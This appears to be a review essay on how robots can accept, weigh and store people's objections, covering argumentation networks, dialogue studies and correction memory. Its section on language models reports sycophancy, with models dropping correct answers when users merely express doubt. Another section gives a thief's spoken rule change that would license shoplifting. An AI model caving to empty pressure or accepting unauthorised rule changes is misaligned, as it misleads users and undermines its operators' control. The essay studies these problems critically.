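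A wheelchair user now says, "There's a ramp under your wheels." The software adds this as an attack of strength 0.9 on the claim about the waiting place. The claim's strength falls to 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.08. The attack on the decision now exceeds the support by 0.52, so the decision's strength falls to 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.52 = 0.24, and the robot moves. The robot can explain the change faithfully because the network contains the reason that failed and the objection that defeated it. This calculation doesn't settle whether the robot should still have the ramp information stored tomorrow.

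When the teenager shouts "Move!", he gives no reason, so the software adds nothing to the network and the decision stays at 0.6 no matter how often he shouts.

### Who sets the starting numbers

The wheelchair user's challenge succeeded because her remark started at 0.9, a number that somebody had to choose. In this network, any attack above 0.25 on the claim about the waiting place would have moved the robot. Suppose the designers distrust strangers and start strangers' claims at 0.2. The claim about the waiting place then falls only to 0.64, the decision ends at 0.52, and the robot stays on the ramp. She is just as right as before, but the designers have decided in advance how much her claims count, using a number she can't see.

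With that lower number, she could still win by repeating herself. If the software stores her second remark as another attack of 0.2, the claim about the waiting place falls to 0.51 and the decision to 0.46, so the robot moves. The method should ignore this kind of persistence. The software could merge repeated remarks into one argument, but two bystanders who have each seen the ramp should count for more than one, so it has to distinguish repetition from independent evidence before it calculates the scores.

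The choice of rule matters as well. An alternative called Quadratic Energy subtracts the total strength of an argument's attackers from that of its supporters to get E. It then moves the argument a fraction E²/(1 + E²) of the way towards 1 if E is positive, or towards 0 if E is negative. With the original numbers, the two rules give these strengths for staying:

| What the wheelchair user adds, at 0.9 | DF-QuAD | Quadratic Energy |
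|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| "There's a ramp under your wheels" (attacks the claim about the waiting place) | 0.24 | 0.49 |
| "I need to get out of the road" (attacks the decision to stay) | 0.42 | 0.34 |

Under DF-QuAD she does better by disputing the robot's fact, and under Quadratic Energy by adding a reason of her own. Under Quadratic Energy, a single attacker can never remove more than half of an argument's strength. Even if she proved beyond doubt that the spot was a ramp, the claim that it was a waiting place would keep a strength of 0.4. That seems wrong for a matter of fact, and a robot using this rule should delete disproved claims from the calculation.

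Most people on a sidewalk couldn't argue that 0.8 should be 0.7, but they could say that the map is two years old, and the software could treat this as an attack on the map's reliability. Designers could make the numbers easier to dispute by storing a reason for each one and letting access groups read the reasons along with the rules.

Enough minor considerations can together outweigh a serious one under these numbers, as they can under the shopping robot's weights. Rules that nothing should outweigh are therefore safer outside the network, as strict limits on its decisions.

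### The case for argumentation

Leofante, Ayoobi and colleagues (2024) argue in *Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation* that a system is contestable only if it explains its decisions, the person has grounds for objecting, the two can interact, and the system can correct whatever the person successfully disputes. Most explanation methods only partly meet these requirements because they give one answer, allow no follow-up, and don't show the steps that led to the decision.

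In their example, a lender requires continuous employment, counts any career break as an interruption, and rejects an applicant who took parental leave. If it tells her only that career breaks counted against her, she can offer evidence about her own breaks. If it shows her the rules, she can object that its definition of continuous employment penalises parents. The lender could then add an exception for parental leave. Leofante and colleagues distinguish objections to an output, to the reasoning behind it, and to the model in general. For a robot on a ramp, the three objections might be "You shouldn't be here", "This isn't a waiting place" and "Robots shouldn't wait at crossings".

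They consider computational argumentation "ideally suited" to this, and cite existing work that uses it to explain decisions, revise stored knowledge and structure dialogues. Most of that work does only one of these, and they acknowledge that combining all three into a complete contestable system will take considerable engineering.

The four requirements are more convincing than the claim that argumentation is the best way to meet them. The shopping robot can already explain a choice, and it will choose differently if someone corrects a fact in its model. An argumentation network's main advantage is that software can add an unforeseen objection without rewriting the existing rules, and anyone can check the resulting calculation. This depends on getting the objection into the network correctly.

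### Working backwards from the result

*Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation* (Yin, Potyka and colleagues, 2025) adds a weight between 0 and 1 to each link. A base score represents how far the system believes an argument, while a link's weight represents how relevant that argument is to the next one. A person can dispute the belief by saying "this isn't a waiting place" or its relevance by saying "so what if it's a waiting place?" In the ramp example, the robot would move if the weight on the supporting link fell below 0.75, even if nobody questioned the map.

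Yin and colleagues define the contestability problem as finding link weights that give a decision the strength a person wants. In their example, a network built from reviews rates a film at 0.827, and a user thinks it deserves 0.3. Their algorithm changes each weight by a tiny amount and measures the effect on the rating. It then adjusts all the weights to move the rating toward the target, and repeats until the rating is within 0.01 of it. They also prove which ratings are attainable, since the arguments and their base scores make some ratings impossible whatever the weights.

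One experiment, which had no human participants, tested the algorithm on random networks of 10 to 100 arguments, with 100 networks for each size. Each target was halfway between the lowest and highest attainable strengths, so a solution always existed. The algorithm always reached the target, in less than 1.5 seconds on average.

This is an odd definition of contestability, because the algorithm doesn't check whether the person has a good objection. The teenager could request a strength of 0.2 for staying, and if that was attainable, the algorithm would look for weights that produce it. That is reasonable for films, where the user's taste is the standard. For a robot in public, the method would be more useful for showing what an objector has to establish. A city official could learn how low the weight on the map's label would have to be for the robot to leave the ramp, and then decide whether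 that weight was sensible.

### A robot that argued about its route

Robots with argumentation software go back more than a decade. Azhar, Parsons and Sklar demonstrated a proof of concept in *An Argumentation-based Dialogue System for Human-Robot Collaboration*. Azhar and Sklar (2016) tested a later version with 60 people, nearly all undergraduates, in *A study measuring the impact of shared decision making*. Each participant worked with a robot to find objects in an arena that only the robot could enter. Moving and taking pictures used up the robot's energy, so the pair had to choose which rooms to search and in what order. They also had to decide what the pictures showed.

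The robot stored its own beliefs, its beliefs about the person's beliefs, and a record of what each had said. These determined the type of dialogue. If the robot believed something and thought the person believed the opposite, it started a persuasion dialogue. If only one of them knew the answer, the other asked for it, and if neither knew, they looked for it together. A software engine searched the robot's beliefs and rules to find evidence for and against each conclusion.

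In one exchange, the robot planned to visit rooms 4, 5, 6 and 3, in that order, while the participant preferred 3, 4, 6 and 5. The robot reported the conflict and offered buttons to agree, disagree or ask why. When the participant asked why, the robot answered that its route had a lower cost, and the participant agreed.

Each participant also worked with a robot that simply obeyed. With the arguing robot, people took longer to plan, but they finished the search faster, the robot travelled less, and the team scored more points. People also trusted the arguing robot more and found it easier to collaborate with. They didn't report significantly more mental effort.

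The design can't show that the arguing caused the better results. The arguing robot used a route planner to propose its own order of rooms, while participants with the obedient robot had to choose an order using a map without distance estimates. A robot that suggested its route and gave no reasons might have done just as well.

We also learn little from the study about how a robot should weigh objections. If the participant clicked "Disagree", the robot gave up its plan and followed theirs, whether or not they had a reason. Azhar and Sklar chose this rule partly because people are legally responsible for what robots do. Participants had no way to tell the robot that it had, say, miscalculated the distance to room 4. The formal rules of the dialogue allow each side to assert only what it can support, but the interface gave the human nowhere to enter that support.

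### Settling a dispute between two users

*Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction* uses a network of arguments to handle a disagreement between a caregiver and a care recipient over whether to repeat a physical test. The researchers collected the arguments in design sessions with health professionals and care recipients. The robot adds its own observations, such as signs that the care recipient might fall. "Repeat" and "don't repeat" start with equal strength, and the robot chooses whichever ends up stronger under the Quadratic Energy rule.

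In one worked example, a caregiver wants to repeat a test because the robot sometimes measures badly and because people deserve a second chance. The argument against repeating it is that the care recipient is short of time. All three arguments start at 0.5, so "repeat" wins by 0.6 to 0.4. The care recipient then loses their balance during a test. The robot adds an argument about the risk of falling, and "don't repeat" wins by 0.505 to 0.495.

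The robot is right to let the new observation count, but the caregiver's early lead is less convincing. The caregiver had two arguments against one, but the two overlap, because a second chance matters mainly if the first measurement may have been wrong. Anyone could gain an advantage in the same way by splitting one reason into two.

In another example, the caregiver has too many patients waiting and gives that reason a strength of 0.9. It outweighs the care recipient's wish for an accurate result, which has a strength of 0.7. When some patients cancel, the caregiver lowers the 0.9 to 0.6 and the decision changes. This works well if the caregiver is honest, but a user who understood the system could rate every argument at 1. The paper proposes future work on a safety layer to detect manipulation. It also considers giving more weight to a caregiver's arguments about health, but warns that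 this could favour caregivers at the expense of care recipients' autonomy.

The network also lets a care recipient who wants to repeat a test make a reply much like "I will catch you", by arguing that someone is available to watch for falls. This attacks the robot's argument about the risk. The researchers calculated the outcome for all 120 combinations of arguments in which the caregiver opposed a repeat, the care recipient wanted one, and the robot had detected a risk of falling. With every base score at 0.5, "repeat" never won, although 3.3% of the combinations were ties. In a separate calculation with every argument in the network active, the offer to watch for falls had little effect, changing the strength of "repeat" by only about 0.01, compared with 0.15 for the risk itself.

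Nobody argued with a real robot in this work, so it shows how the calculation behaves but not whether people would accept the results. People might object to having their disagreement reduced to one number at all. In *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026) point out that people can legitimately rank values differently, and that a single recommendation may conceal whose priorities prevailed. A robot could at least tell the care recipient that it had followed the caregiver's reasons rather than theirs.

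### Negotiating who does what

Black and Sklar (2016) contrast argumentation with negotiation, in which the parties can't exchange reasons for their positions. The robot in *Mixed-Initiative Dialog for Human-Robot Collaborative Manipulation* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) falls between the two. It talks with a person in ordinary language about who should do each step of a household job, and it gives reasons, but it doesn't weigh the person's reasons as arguments.

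The robot, MICoBot, scores both doing a step itself and asking the person to do it, with lower scores being better. Its own score is the time that a model trained in simulation predicts it will take, with a penalty for likely failure. The score for asking is the time the person would need, multiplied by a factor for the value of human effort and divided by the estimated chance that they will agree to help. If a step would take someone 10 seconds, the factor is 2 and the chance is 50%, the score is 10 × 2 ÷ 0.5 = 40. A language model estimates the chance from the tone of the conversation so far. Another part of the system turns requests such as "you fetch the scissors" into constraints on the plan.

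Eighteen people each worked with MICoBot and with a comparison system in which a language model made the decisions alone. They opened and poured out a package, assembled a toy car or packed a gift box. MICoBot completed the whole job in 78% of trials, compared with 28% for the language model. People did 40% of the steps with MICoBot and 18% with the language model, but MICoBot also outperformed a calculated baseline that randomly assigned people the same share of steps as MICoBot did.

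In one conversation, the robot changed its plan when a participant corrected a fact, but held its position on a step it couldn't perform. It had asked the participant to open a package with the scissors on the coffee table, and the participant replied that there were no scissors there. The robot accepted this and offered to bring them. The participant then said that the robot should also do the cutting. The robot answered that it couldn't, and the participant agreed to cut the package open once the robot had brought the scissors.

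The language model on its own often accepted requests it couldn't fulfil, which led to failures. MICoBot rejected such requests more reliably because its planner included a separate estimate of the robot's abilities. If a person's requests make the job impossible, the planner drops the most recent conflicting request and the robot explains why.

Because of this firmness, a person can't argue the robot out of a wrong estimate by pointing out that it cut open a similar package yesterday. The robot also can't distinguish someone with a sore wrist from someone who merely sounds grumpy. It estimates a lower chance of help from either person, so it is less likely to ask. That may be considerate in a household helper, but it rewards reluctance whether or not there is a reason for it.

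### Turning speech into arguments

In the ramp example, the software immediately classified "There's a ramp under your wheels" as an attack on the claim about the waiting place. If it had recorded the remark as support, correct arithmetic would have raised the decision's score from 0.6 to 0.69, and the wheelchair user's objection would have strengthened the robot's case for staying.

None of the argumentation robots solves the problem of extracting arguments from speech. Azhar and Sklar avoided it by giving users buttons. *Computational Argumentation-based Chatbots* (2024), a survey, notes that the restricted options made it easier for the robot to find an appropriate argument. Users of the multi-user system choose from a prepared list before the session starts, which is practical in a clinic but not on a sidewalk. The paper on that system leaves extracting arguments from speech to future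 work and suggests that language models might help.

MICoBot accepts free-form speech, but in one case it failed to weigh a participant's objection on its merits. While packing a gift, the participant offered to flatten the tissue paper if the robot would hold the toy car. The robot replied by asking for help with the lid. The participant explained again, and the robot said that it couldn't wrap the ribbons. The participant eventually gave up and agreed to put the lid on. The objection never reached the part of the system that could have acted on it.

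Mirsky and colleagues point out that any formal method's guarantees hold only if the software has extracted the arguments accurately and completely. They recommend keeping links to the evidence and letting users correct both the claims and the relations between them. For a robot, this could mean repeating the objection before acting on it: "You mean this is a ramp, so I shouldn't wait here?" The check takes a few seconds, which someone stopped in traffic may not have. If moving is safe and easy to undo, the robot should move first and check afterwards.

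They also note that a dispute about a fact calls for inquiry, competing plans call for deliberation, and conflicting interests may call for negotiation. For example, a robot that recorded "That's not a waiting place" as a preference would start to negotiate when it should have inspected the ground.

### Language models that give way

Language models are the obvious tool for extracting arguments from speech, and in some robots they also make the decisions. But they often abandon a correct answer when a person merely expresses doubt. Researchers call this *sycophancy*, a term that also covers flattery and agreement with a user's opinions.

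Models differ widely in how often they give up correct answers after objections without any content. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) reports tests of three small models on questions that each had already shown it could answer. These objections made Llama-3.1-8B give up 38.6% of its correct answers, Mistral-7B 10.7%, and Gemma-2-9B 0.8%.

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) reports higher rates on SycEval, a test that uses medical and mathematical questions. The finished versions of three open models abandoned correct answers in 43% to 68% of cases. The mildest of the test's four kinds of objection gave no reason, but the others added a claim of authority, a justification or a citation. The rates therefore include cases in which the models gave in to bad reasons. A robot would also have to resist such reasons, for example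 if the teenager said that he worked for the city.

The question "Are you sure?" can help a model correct a wrong answer, so the model shouldn't simply ignore it. In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) asked four small models multiple-choice questions and told each one, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" He counted how often a model dropped a right answer and how often it corrected a wrong one. When Qwen3-4B could write only about 70 words before answering again, it dropped 8.4% of its right answers and corrected 12.3% of its wrong ones. With room for about 750 words, it dropped 13.6% and corrected 43.2%, and its overall accuracy rose by 5.7 percentage points.

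Whether the question helps depends on how often the model was right to begin with. If a is its initial accuracy, c the share of wrong answers it corrects and k the share of right answers it drops, then accuracy changes by

(1 − a)c − ak

and improves only if a is less than c/(c + k). For Qwen3-4B with long replies, the break-even point is about 76%, and its initial accuracy was 66%. Now suppose that a robot makes the right decision 95% of the time and responds to doubt at the same rates. Asking "Are you sure?" after every decision would reduce its accuracy to about 84%. The more reliable a robot is, the more damage it does by giving way to people who offer no reason.

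*Not One Belief* (2026) reports a less encouraging result for short factual answers. Empty challenges made models drop correct answers but didn't lead them to repair wrong ones. The difference may lie in the questions. A model can find a mistake in its reasoning by working through the problem again, but extra reasoning won't supply a fact it never learned.

Lee also found that a model's words are a poor guide to whether it has changed its answer. OLMo-2 7B began 80% of its long replies to questions from a general-knowledge test with a concession such as "You're right", but it changed only about 20% of its correct answers. A robot that behaved like this would often tell the wheelchair user that they were right but still stay on the ramp.

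### What reduces it

The simplest remedy is to instruct the model not to change its answer without a reason. Lee tried this with Qwen3-4B and short replies, and it made no measurable difference. He also tried *steering*, which adds a fixed pattern to a model's internal activity to push its behavior in one direction. At one setting, the model never dropped a right answer, but corrections of wrong answers also fell, from 13.8% to 1.5%. Steering only when another predictor classified the first answer as right improved accuracy by at most one percentage point.

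Longer replies worked better, mainly by increasing corrections, but they didn't reliably reduce caving. A robot often has no time for 750 words of reasoning, and Lee found that doubt helped least in short replies.

*Not One Belief* and Yang and colleagues both cite earlier work that reduced sycophancy by training models further on simple artificial examples. Researchers disagree about which stage of training causes the problem. Many blame preference training, which teaches a model to produce answers people prefer. Yang and colleagues found that sycophancy was already well established before that stage, which increased it in only four of nine comparisons. They recommend changing the training data from the beginning. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes conflicting results. In one study, models' tendency to give way grew mainly during preference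 training, while in another, earlier training made models firmer. A robot maker who buys a finished model can't change most of this, but can compare models before choosing one.

All of these experiments used models with at most nine billion parameters, so they are weak evidence about the strongest models of 2026. They also used conversations and exam questions, not robots. But a small model is a plausible choice for a robot that has to run its software on board. Because the models differed widely, it is worth testing them with both good and bad challenges.

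Designers can also limit the language model to translation, as Love and colleagues suggest for people's questions. Separate software would then change the decision only in response to a new argument or observation, so insistence alone could not directly change it. The model might still invent a reason the teenager never gave or assign his remark too high a starting strength.

When someone asks "Are you sure?", a robot can also point its camera at the ground, which a language model answering exam questions cannot do. The question is a reason to look again, though not a reason to move. If the camera shows a ramp, the robot has its own evidence for changing the decision.

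## Turning an accepted correction into changed behaviour

Suppose the robot sees the ramp and moves off it. If it stops on the same ramp the next morning, the wheelchair user has to win the same argument again, and so does everyone else who needs that ramp. Her objection improves the robot's later behavior only if it changes something that the robot will use again. She could win any of four changes:

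| What changes | Example | Where the robot then behaves differently |
|---|---|---|
| This action | The robot moves off the ramp | Nowhere else |
| A fact | The map now marks this spot as a ramp | At this corner |
| A rule | "Never wait on a ramp" | At every ramp it recognises |
| A ranking | "Letting someone out of the road comes before waiting your turn" | Wherever those two rules conflict |

Starship's 2019 map update changed a fact rather than a rule. A new rule would have covered other corners too, but a bad one would have done damage at all of them.

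### Adding and removing rules by speech

*Engaging in Dialogue about an Agent's Norms and Behaviors* (Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues, 2019) describes how a user can change an agent's rules in ordinary language. Arnold and colleagues show this with the shopping robot. A sentence that begins "you must" or "you must not" adds a rule, and one that begins "you may" or "you don't have to" removes one.

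In one example, a person tells the robot that it must not leave the store. The robot answers "Okay" and lists the new rule with its two old ones. When asked which rules it broke, it now includes the rule against leaving the store, although it left before that rule existed. The person then says, "You may leave the store," and the robot goes back to two rules.

The new rule conflicts with the old rule about bringing things home, because the robot can't bring anything home without leaving the shop, but the robot doesn't mention this. Which rule prevails depends on the new rule's priority and weight, and the person specifies neither. If the robot gives it low priority and a weight of 1, the same as the old rule, then buying the glasses and leaving has a penalty of 2, one for the missing watch and one for leaving. Staying in the shop forever also has a penalty of 2, one for each item that never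 gets home. If the new rule has high priority instead, staying is better, with a penalty of (0, 2) against (1, 1) for leaving, where the first number is the high-priority penalty. The owner might discover the conflict only when the robot fails to come home.

The commands also cover only one of the three lasting changes in the table. No command changes a ranking, so the owner can't tell the robot that her medicine matters more than paying for a paper bag. She could only remove the rule against theft altogether. She can't correct a fact by speech either. Arnold and colleagues leave open how a robot could encourage people to correct its mistakes about the world.

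### Trying a change before adopting it

A person can also try out a change with "suppose". In the published dialogue, the person says, "Suppose you didn't have to leave the store while holding everything." The robot plans the trip again without that rule. It reports that it would follow only the rule against shoplifting and would have left the store without breaking any rules. The person says, "Make it so," and the robot adopts the change.

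An owner might sensibly make this change because she knows that the robot can't afford both items and wants it to stop counting the missing watch as a failure. But that rule was the robot's only reason to buy anything. Without it, the robot can come home with nothing and without recording a failure. If she had just said "You don't have to," she would have heard the same "Okay" and learned the consequence after the next trip. The preview lets her find out while the old rule is still in force, if she notices what is missing from the answer. The person in the dialogue adopts the change anyway.

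This preview, "I would have left the store", describes only one of several things the robot might have done. With only the shoplifting rule left, it could also have bought the glasses or stayed in the shop forever without breaking a rule. The preview also covers only the trip the robot has just made. A ban on waiting on ramps might work well at one corner but leave the robot with nowhere to stop at another. Designers could replay many past trips under a proposed rule and show the person which ones would change.

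### Who may change a rule

The shopping robot answers "Okay" to every change in these dialogues without asking who is speaking. Arnold and colleagues imagine a boardwalk robot that only an authorised city official could redirect, but they describe no such check for the shopping robot. A thief could tell it, "You may leave the store while holding something you have not bought." If the software interpreted the sentence correctly, it would remove the rule against shoplifting, and taking both items without paying would then break no rules. If questioned afterwards, the robot would give an accurate explanation of the theft.

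Briggs and Scheutz's earlier rules made a robot's duty to obey depend on the speaker's role. A correction needs a stricter check than an order because it remains in force after the speaker has gone. The software would have to identify the speaker and determine which rules that person's role allows them to change. The owner might change the shopping list and the shopkeeper might close off an aisle, but neither should be able to permit theft. New restrictions need checking as well as removals, because "You must not leave the store" could trap the robot.

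Each rule would also need a record of who set it, when and why, and where it applies. The robot could then treat a shopkeeper's "you may" as cancelling the shopkeeper's own rule but not the owner's. The date would let the robot distinguish breaking a rule from acting before the rule existed.

An authority check shouldn't stop bystanders from challenging the robot. A wheelchair user who says "This is a ramp" is stating a fact that the robot can check whoever she is. She could also use "suppose" without any authority, because it changes nothing. If the robot answered that it could have waited two metres back without breaking any other rule, she would have a strong case to put to the operator. Only the operator would need authority to say "make it so", and the robot could stay off that ramp in the meantime.

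### Learning reasons from a judge's objections

With the shopping robot, the person has to formulate the rule. Baum and colleagues propose an agent that works out the rule from an objection to a single case. A *moral judge*, which can be a person or a program, watches the agent and objects when it violates a duty. Each objection consists of what the agent should have done and the fact that was the reason for doing it.

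If the agent has no rule linking that fact to that duty, it adds one. Either way, it then ranks the rule above every rule it was acting on at the time. In the bridge world, suppose the agent has rules about waiting and rescuing but no ranking between them. When they conflict, it picks waiting at random, and the judge objects that it should have rescued the person in the water because they were drowning. The agent already has that rule, so it only adds the ranking, and it will put rescue first in later conflicts of this kind.

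This goes further than the shopping robot's commands, because an ordinary complaint can change how the robot ranks its rules. But the update can change rankings that nobody disputed. A delivery robot on a ramp might be following two rules: wait for the signal, and keep clear of a child behind it. A wheelchair user objects that it should have left the ramp because she was in the road. The update ranks clearing the ramp above both rules, although she disputed only the first, so the robot might later back into a child to clear a ramp.

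Lisa Dargasz built a working prototype for a master's thesis, *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*. A program played the judge, and the agent learned both rules and their ranking within 100 episodes of feedback. Someone ended up in the water in 631 of 1,000 test episodes, and the agent carried out a rescue every time. The two duties conflicted in 44 episodes, and in each one the agent pushed someone off the bridge on its way to the rescue, as the learned ranking allowed.

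For comparison, Dargasz trained another agent with rewards alone. It pushed nobody and rescued people in every episode where someone needed rescuing. It had learned that it could wait one step for the person on the bridge to move and still arrive in time. This agent had an advantage because it had trained for 30,000 episodes in the same setting and had even learned where the person would fall in. The judge was assumed not to know how long a drowning person could last. Still, the strict ranking was too broad when a short wait would have satisfied both duties.

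Someone the agent had pushed could fairly object, "You had time to let me pass." The agent can't accept that reason because an objection may cite only facts on its list. In the bridge world, the only listed facts are that someone is on the bridge and that someone is drowning. The nearest available objection is that the agent should have waited because someone was on the bridge. Accepting this would give the agent contradictory rankings, since it would rank waiting above rescue but also keep its existing ranking of rescue above waiting.

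Baum and colleagues acknowledge that people may give inconsistent feedback and leave the problem to future work. If one person ranks one rule above another and a second person reverses the order, their definitions, taken literally, would make each rule defeat the other. The agent would then have neither duty and would go on delivering its package. Further objections of the same kind couldn't repair this, because the update ranks the judge's rule above the rules the agent acted on, and here it acted on none. A robot could avoid the problem by checking whether a new ranking would create a circle before accepting it, and by telling the second person what reason the first one gave.

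The prototype also shows how an agent can accept a rule and still disappoint the person who taught it. Dargasz's judge expected the agent to stay off the bridge while anyone was on it, but the agent had learned only to avoid collisions. The judge also wanted it to rescue whoever fell in first, but it went to the nearest person. The judge kept objecting, and the agent disregarded the objections because it already had the rules. The fault lay in the hand-written rewards used to train it to follow those rules, which the judge's objections couldn't change. Repeated complaints about a rule the robot already cites are therefore a sign that engineers should look at its training.

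### Storing corrections and reusing them

Other researchers let people correct how a robot does a job, then store those corrections for later use. An early system, in *Distilling and Retrieving Generalizable Knowledge for Robot Manipulation via Language Corrections* (2023), extracts general lessons from what people say and retrieves them for similar tasks. *Yell At Your Robot* (2024) reports a 20% higher success rate on three two-armed tasks, with spoken corrections as the only extra training signal. It also notes that corrections help only if the robot's movement controller can carry out what people tell it to do.

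In *A Few Words Go a Long Way*, Chen, Jain and colleagues (2026) use a language model to write a robot's program. When the robot fails, a person can correct it by saying, for example, "grasp the cup from the top". The model then rewrites the program and saves a short rule or piece of code, which it rereads before writing later programs. Six people first corrected a robot arm as it stood a cup upright on a table. The researchers then tested the arm on standing a box upright on a shelf. With the saved corrections, the arm succeeded for four of the six people, compared with none without them. When people could also correct the arm during the second task, the saved corrections from the first reduced the average number of new corrections needed from 4.67 to 0.83.

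The two failures came from people who had made only one correction on the first task. The robot's grasping was erratic, so a bad method sometimes worked, and nobody corrected it. Six participants are too few to establish how many corrections are enough, but the explanation is plausible. It also applies to sidewalks, where a robot that waits on a ramp at a quiet hour gets no complaint to learn from.

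Christie, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Corrections to Generalized Skills*, pooled 224 corrections that 20 participants gave while a simulated robot arm attempted 20 household tasks. A language model paraphrased each correction and filed it under the action and object involved. It also looked for broader lessons, so "you hit the table while you were moving" might become advice to stay a safe height above the table. Later it merged similar entries and removed contradictory ones. With this collection, the simulated robot succeeded 78% of the time on five tasks for which nobody had given corrections.

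Merging the corrections helped most where the robot had been applying them to the wrong task. With the unmerged collection, it retrieved irrelevant advice and poured from a can successfully in 40% of simulated attempts, compared with 100% after merging. On a real arm, where people could keep correcting it, overall success was similar with either collection, at 84% and 88%. A correction applied too broadly causes odd behavior in a task nobody complained about. For example, a robot that always stayed well above the table could never wipe it.

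The method for removing contradictions would be risky in a dispute about norms. When a correction conflicts with code that has already worked, the language model drops the correction. That makes sense for opening a toaster, where the only aim is to get it open. But a delivery robot's code for waiting on a ramp may have worked hundreds of times, if working means that the package arrived. The method could then delete the wheelchair user's objection as an error.

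A stored correction also needs its reason in a form the robot can use. *Extensible Grounding of Speech for Robot Instruction* (2018) gives the example of a user telling a robot to bring beer through the hallway because that way it won't block the TV. The robot stores the preference and attaches the reason as a comment it can repeat later. If the user moved the TV into the hallway, the robot would still go that way and still give the TV as its reason. In Baum and colleagues' design, by contrast, the reason is the condition that triggers the rule, so the duty lapses when that condition no longer holds.

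A robot that learns from individual cases can infer the wrong rule, so letting people state rules as well can help. The robot in *That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots* (2018) infers rules from permissions for single objects, and a user can correct a wrong rule by stating the right one. The inferred rules predicted more than 76% of permissions correctly, even with few examples and uncertainty about who owned what.

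### Outdated facts and false corrections

Correcting a fact means removing the old one as well as storing the new one. *CarryOn* (2026) describes a test in which researchers moved objects while a robot's memory still held their old locations. In the trials with text requests, the robot observed the change and fully corrected its memory in 76 of 88 cases. It went to the right place on the next request in 83. In at least seven trials, the robot therefore went to the right place although its memory was still wrong, which could have caused a mistake later. Checking a correction requires inspecting the stored fact as well as watching the next trip.

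The person may also be wrong, or lying. *Knowing When to Yield* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) points out that research on correcting robots has largely assumed that the correction is right. The paper's software treats a correction as a claim to accept, reject, check or ask about, depending on which option has the lowest expected cost. In one example, a simulated user says that a saltshaker is in a cabinet. The software has no information about whether this is true, so accepting or rejecting the claim has an expected cost of 0.5, compared with 0.25 for asking the user and 0.10 for looking. The software opens the cabinet, finds only a bottle and a plate, and rejects the claim.

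Looking takes effort, so another version uses knowledge of where objects usually are. It needed fewer checks and questions, and it judged about 99% of claims correctly in two sets of simulated household tasks. But this knowledge can count against someone who reports something unusual. With the numbers used in the saltshaker example, the software would reject any claim it rated less than 10% likely, without looking. A report of a ramp in the middle of a block might be such a claim. These tests used text alone, with no real people or robots.

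Malicious teaching is harder to catch when it concerns a rule, because the robot can't check by observation whether "you may push past people" is a good one. A partial defence is to prevent a single answer from overwriting what the robot has learned. In *What am I allowed to do here?* (2020), a Pepper humanoid robot asks a person which actions are required, forbidden or permitted in a particular room. It stores each norm with a degree of certainty, which later answers adjust. However, it treats the first answer as fully certain, and someone who kept giving the same bad answer could presumably change what the robot has learned. A maliciously taught robot may also give consistent and faithful reasons, so people may discover the bad rule only when somebody asks who added it.

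### When one person's correction binds another

A robot can apply a sincere and correct correction to the wrong people. Christie and colleagues file corrections by action and object, not by speaker. This is harmless when the lesson is to turn a handle further. But suppose a resident who cycles to work tells a household robot to bring a rain jacket on wet mornings. If the robot stores this as a rule for the whole household, it will also bring a jacket to a housemate who drives. If the housemate then objects and the robot keeps only the latest instruction, it will stop bringing the cyclist's jacket too. The two residents could keep reversing each other's corrections without knowing it, each thinking the robot had forgotten.

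In *LUDIUS*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested leading AI models as the controller of a simulated household robot in 750 scored episodes. Before each episode, the models received a record of the week's earlier conversations and could look up what residents had said. The models generally did well at remembering, but all of them did worst in the set of episodes involving several people, especially when residents made competing requests.

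A robot can prevent the simplest conflicts between housemates' corrections by asking "Just for you, or for everyone?" before it stores one. If the answer is "for everyone", the robot needs to check whether the speaker may decide that, and the other housemates need a way to find out about the new rule and dispute it.

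## Choosing when to speak and how to word the reason

A household robot would soon become a nuisance if it asked "Just for you, or for everyone?" after every remark or explained each trip to the coat rack. But if it keeps quiet until someone asks, its answer may come too late to be useful. *In Terms of Explainability* (2026) sorts explanations by whether they come before, during or after the event they explain. The timing matters to someone who wants to contest a decision, because she may be able to prevent the event beforehand or change it while it is happening, but afterwards she can only complain or try to influence the next one. Ackerman would have gained most from hearing the robot's reason before she started across Forbes Avenue, when she could still have stayed on the sidewalk.

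Explaining also takes time and computing power away from the robot's task, as Arnold and colleagues point out. They think a robot may have to accept this when a simple explanation could change what happens next. In one of their examples, a robot with a low battery stays still because it might hit a child who is blocking its charging station. Without an explanation, this looks like a failure to recharge. If the robot mentions the child, a parent can clear the way.

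### Noticing that someone wants a reason

The easiest way to find out whether people want an explanation is to let them ask. Stange and Kopp (2023), in *Towards Robots That Meet Users' Need for Explanation*, describe systems that let people ask by pressing a button and others that respond to spoken questions. But when they tested their own robot, participants hesitated to ask for explanations even though the researchers had told them to. People hurrying past a robot on the street get no such instructions, so they will probably ask even less.

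A robot could instead look for signs of confusion, such as someone staring at it or repeating an order. These signs are ambiguous, because a person who stops beside a robot at a corner may just be waiting for the light. The robot could also keep a model of what the user understands and offer an explanation when it detects a gap. Stange and Kopp consider this less disruptive than buttons but less reliable.

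The robot's own behavior is another clue to when people want an explanation. *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (Wang, Calandra and Klös, 2025) surveyed 33 people about a kitchen robot that does unexpected things. In one scenario, a user asks it to load the used cups into the dishwasher, and it goes to the dishwasher first, leaving the cups on the table. Participants rated their surprise from 1 to 5 and said whether they wanted an explanation. Each extra point of surprise multiplied the odds of wanting one by 3.3. The fitted model predicts that about 42% of people who aren't surprised at all would want an explanation, compared with 99% of those who are extremely surprised.

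Wang and colleagues therefore give the robot a list of which actions people expect to follow others, such as going through a door after opening it. If the robot's next action isn't on the list, it explains the action first and then adds it to the list. Each user can have a separate list, because the person who ordered the cleaning knows why the robot is going to the kitchen and a housemate may not.

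This method suits a home better than a street, where the robot doesn't know what a stranger has already seen or heard. It also has the robot explain only behavior that surprises people. Someone who passes the same corner every day may expect to find a robot on the ramp and still object to it. A robot in public could also give its reason whenever it blocks, delays or refuses someone, even when its behavior is routine.

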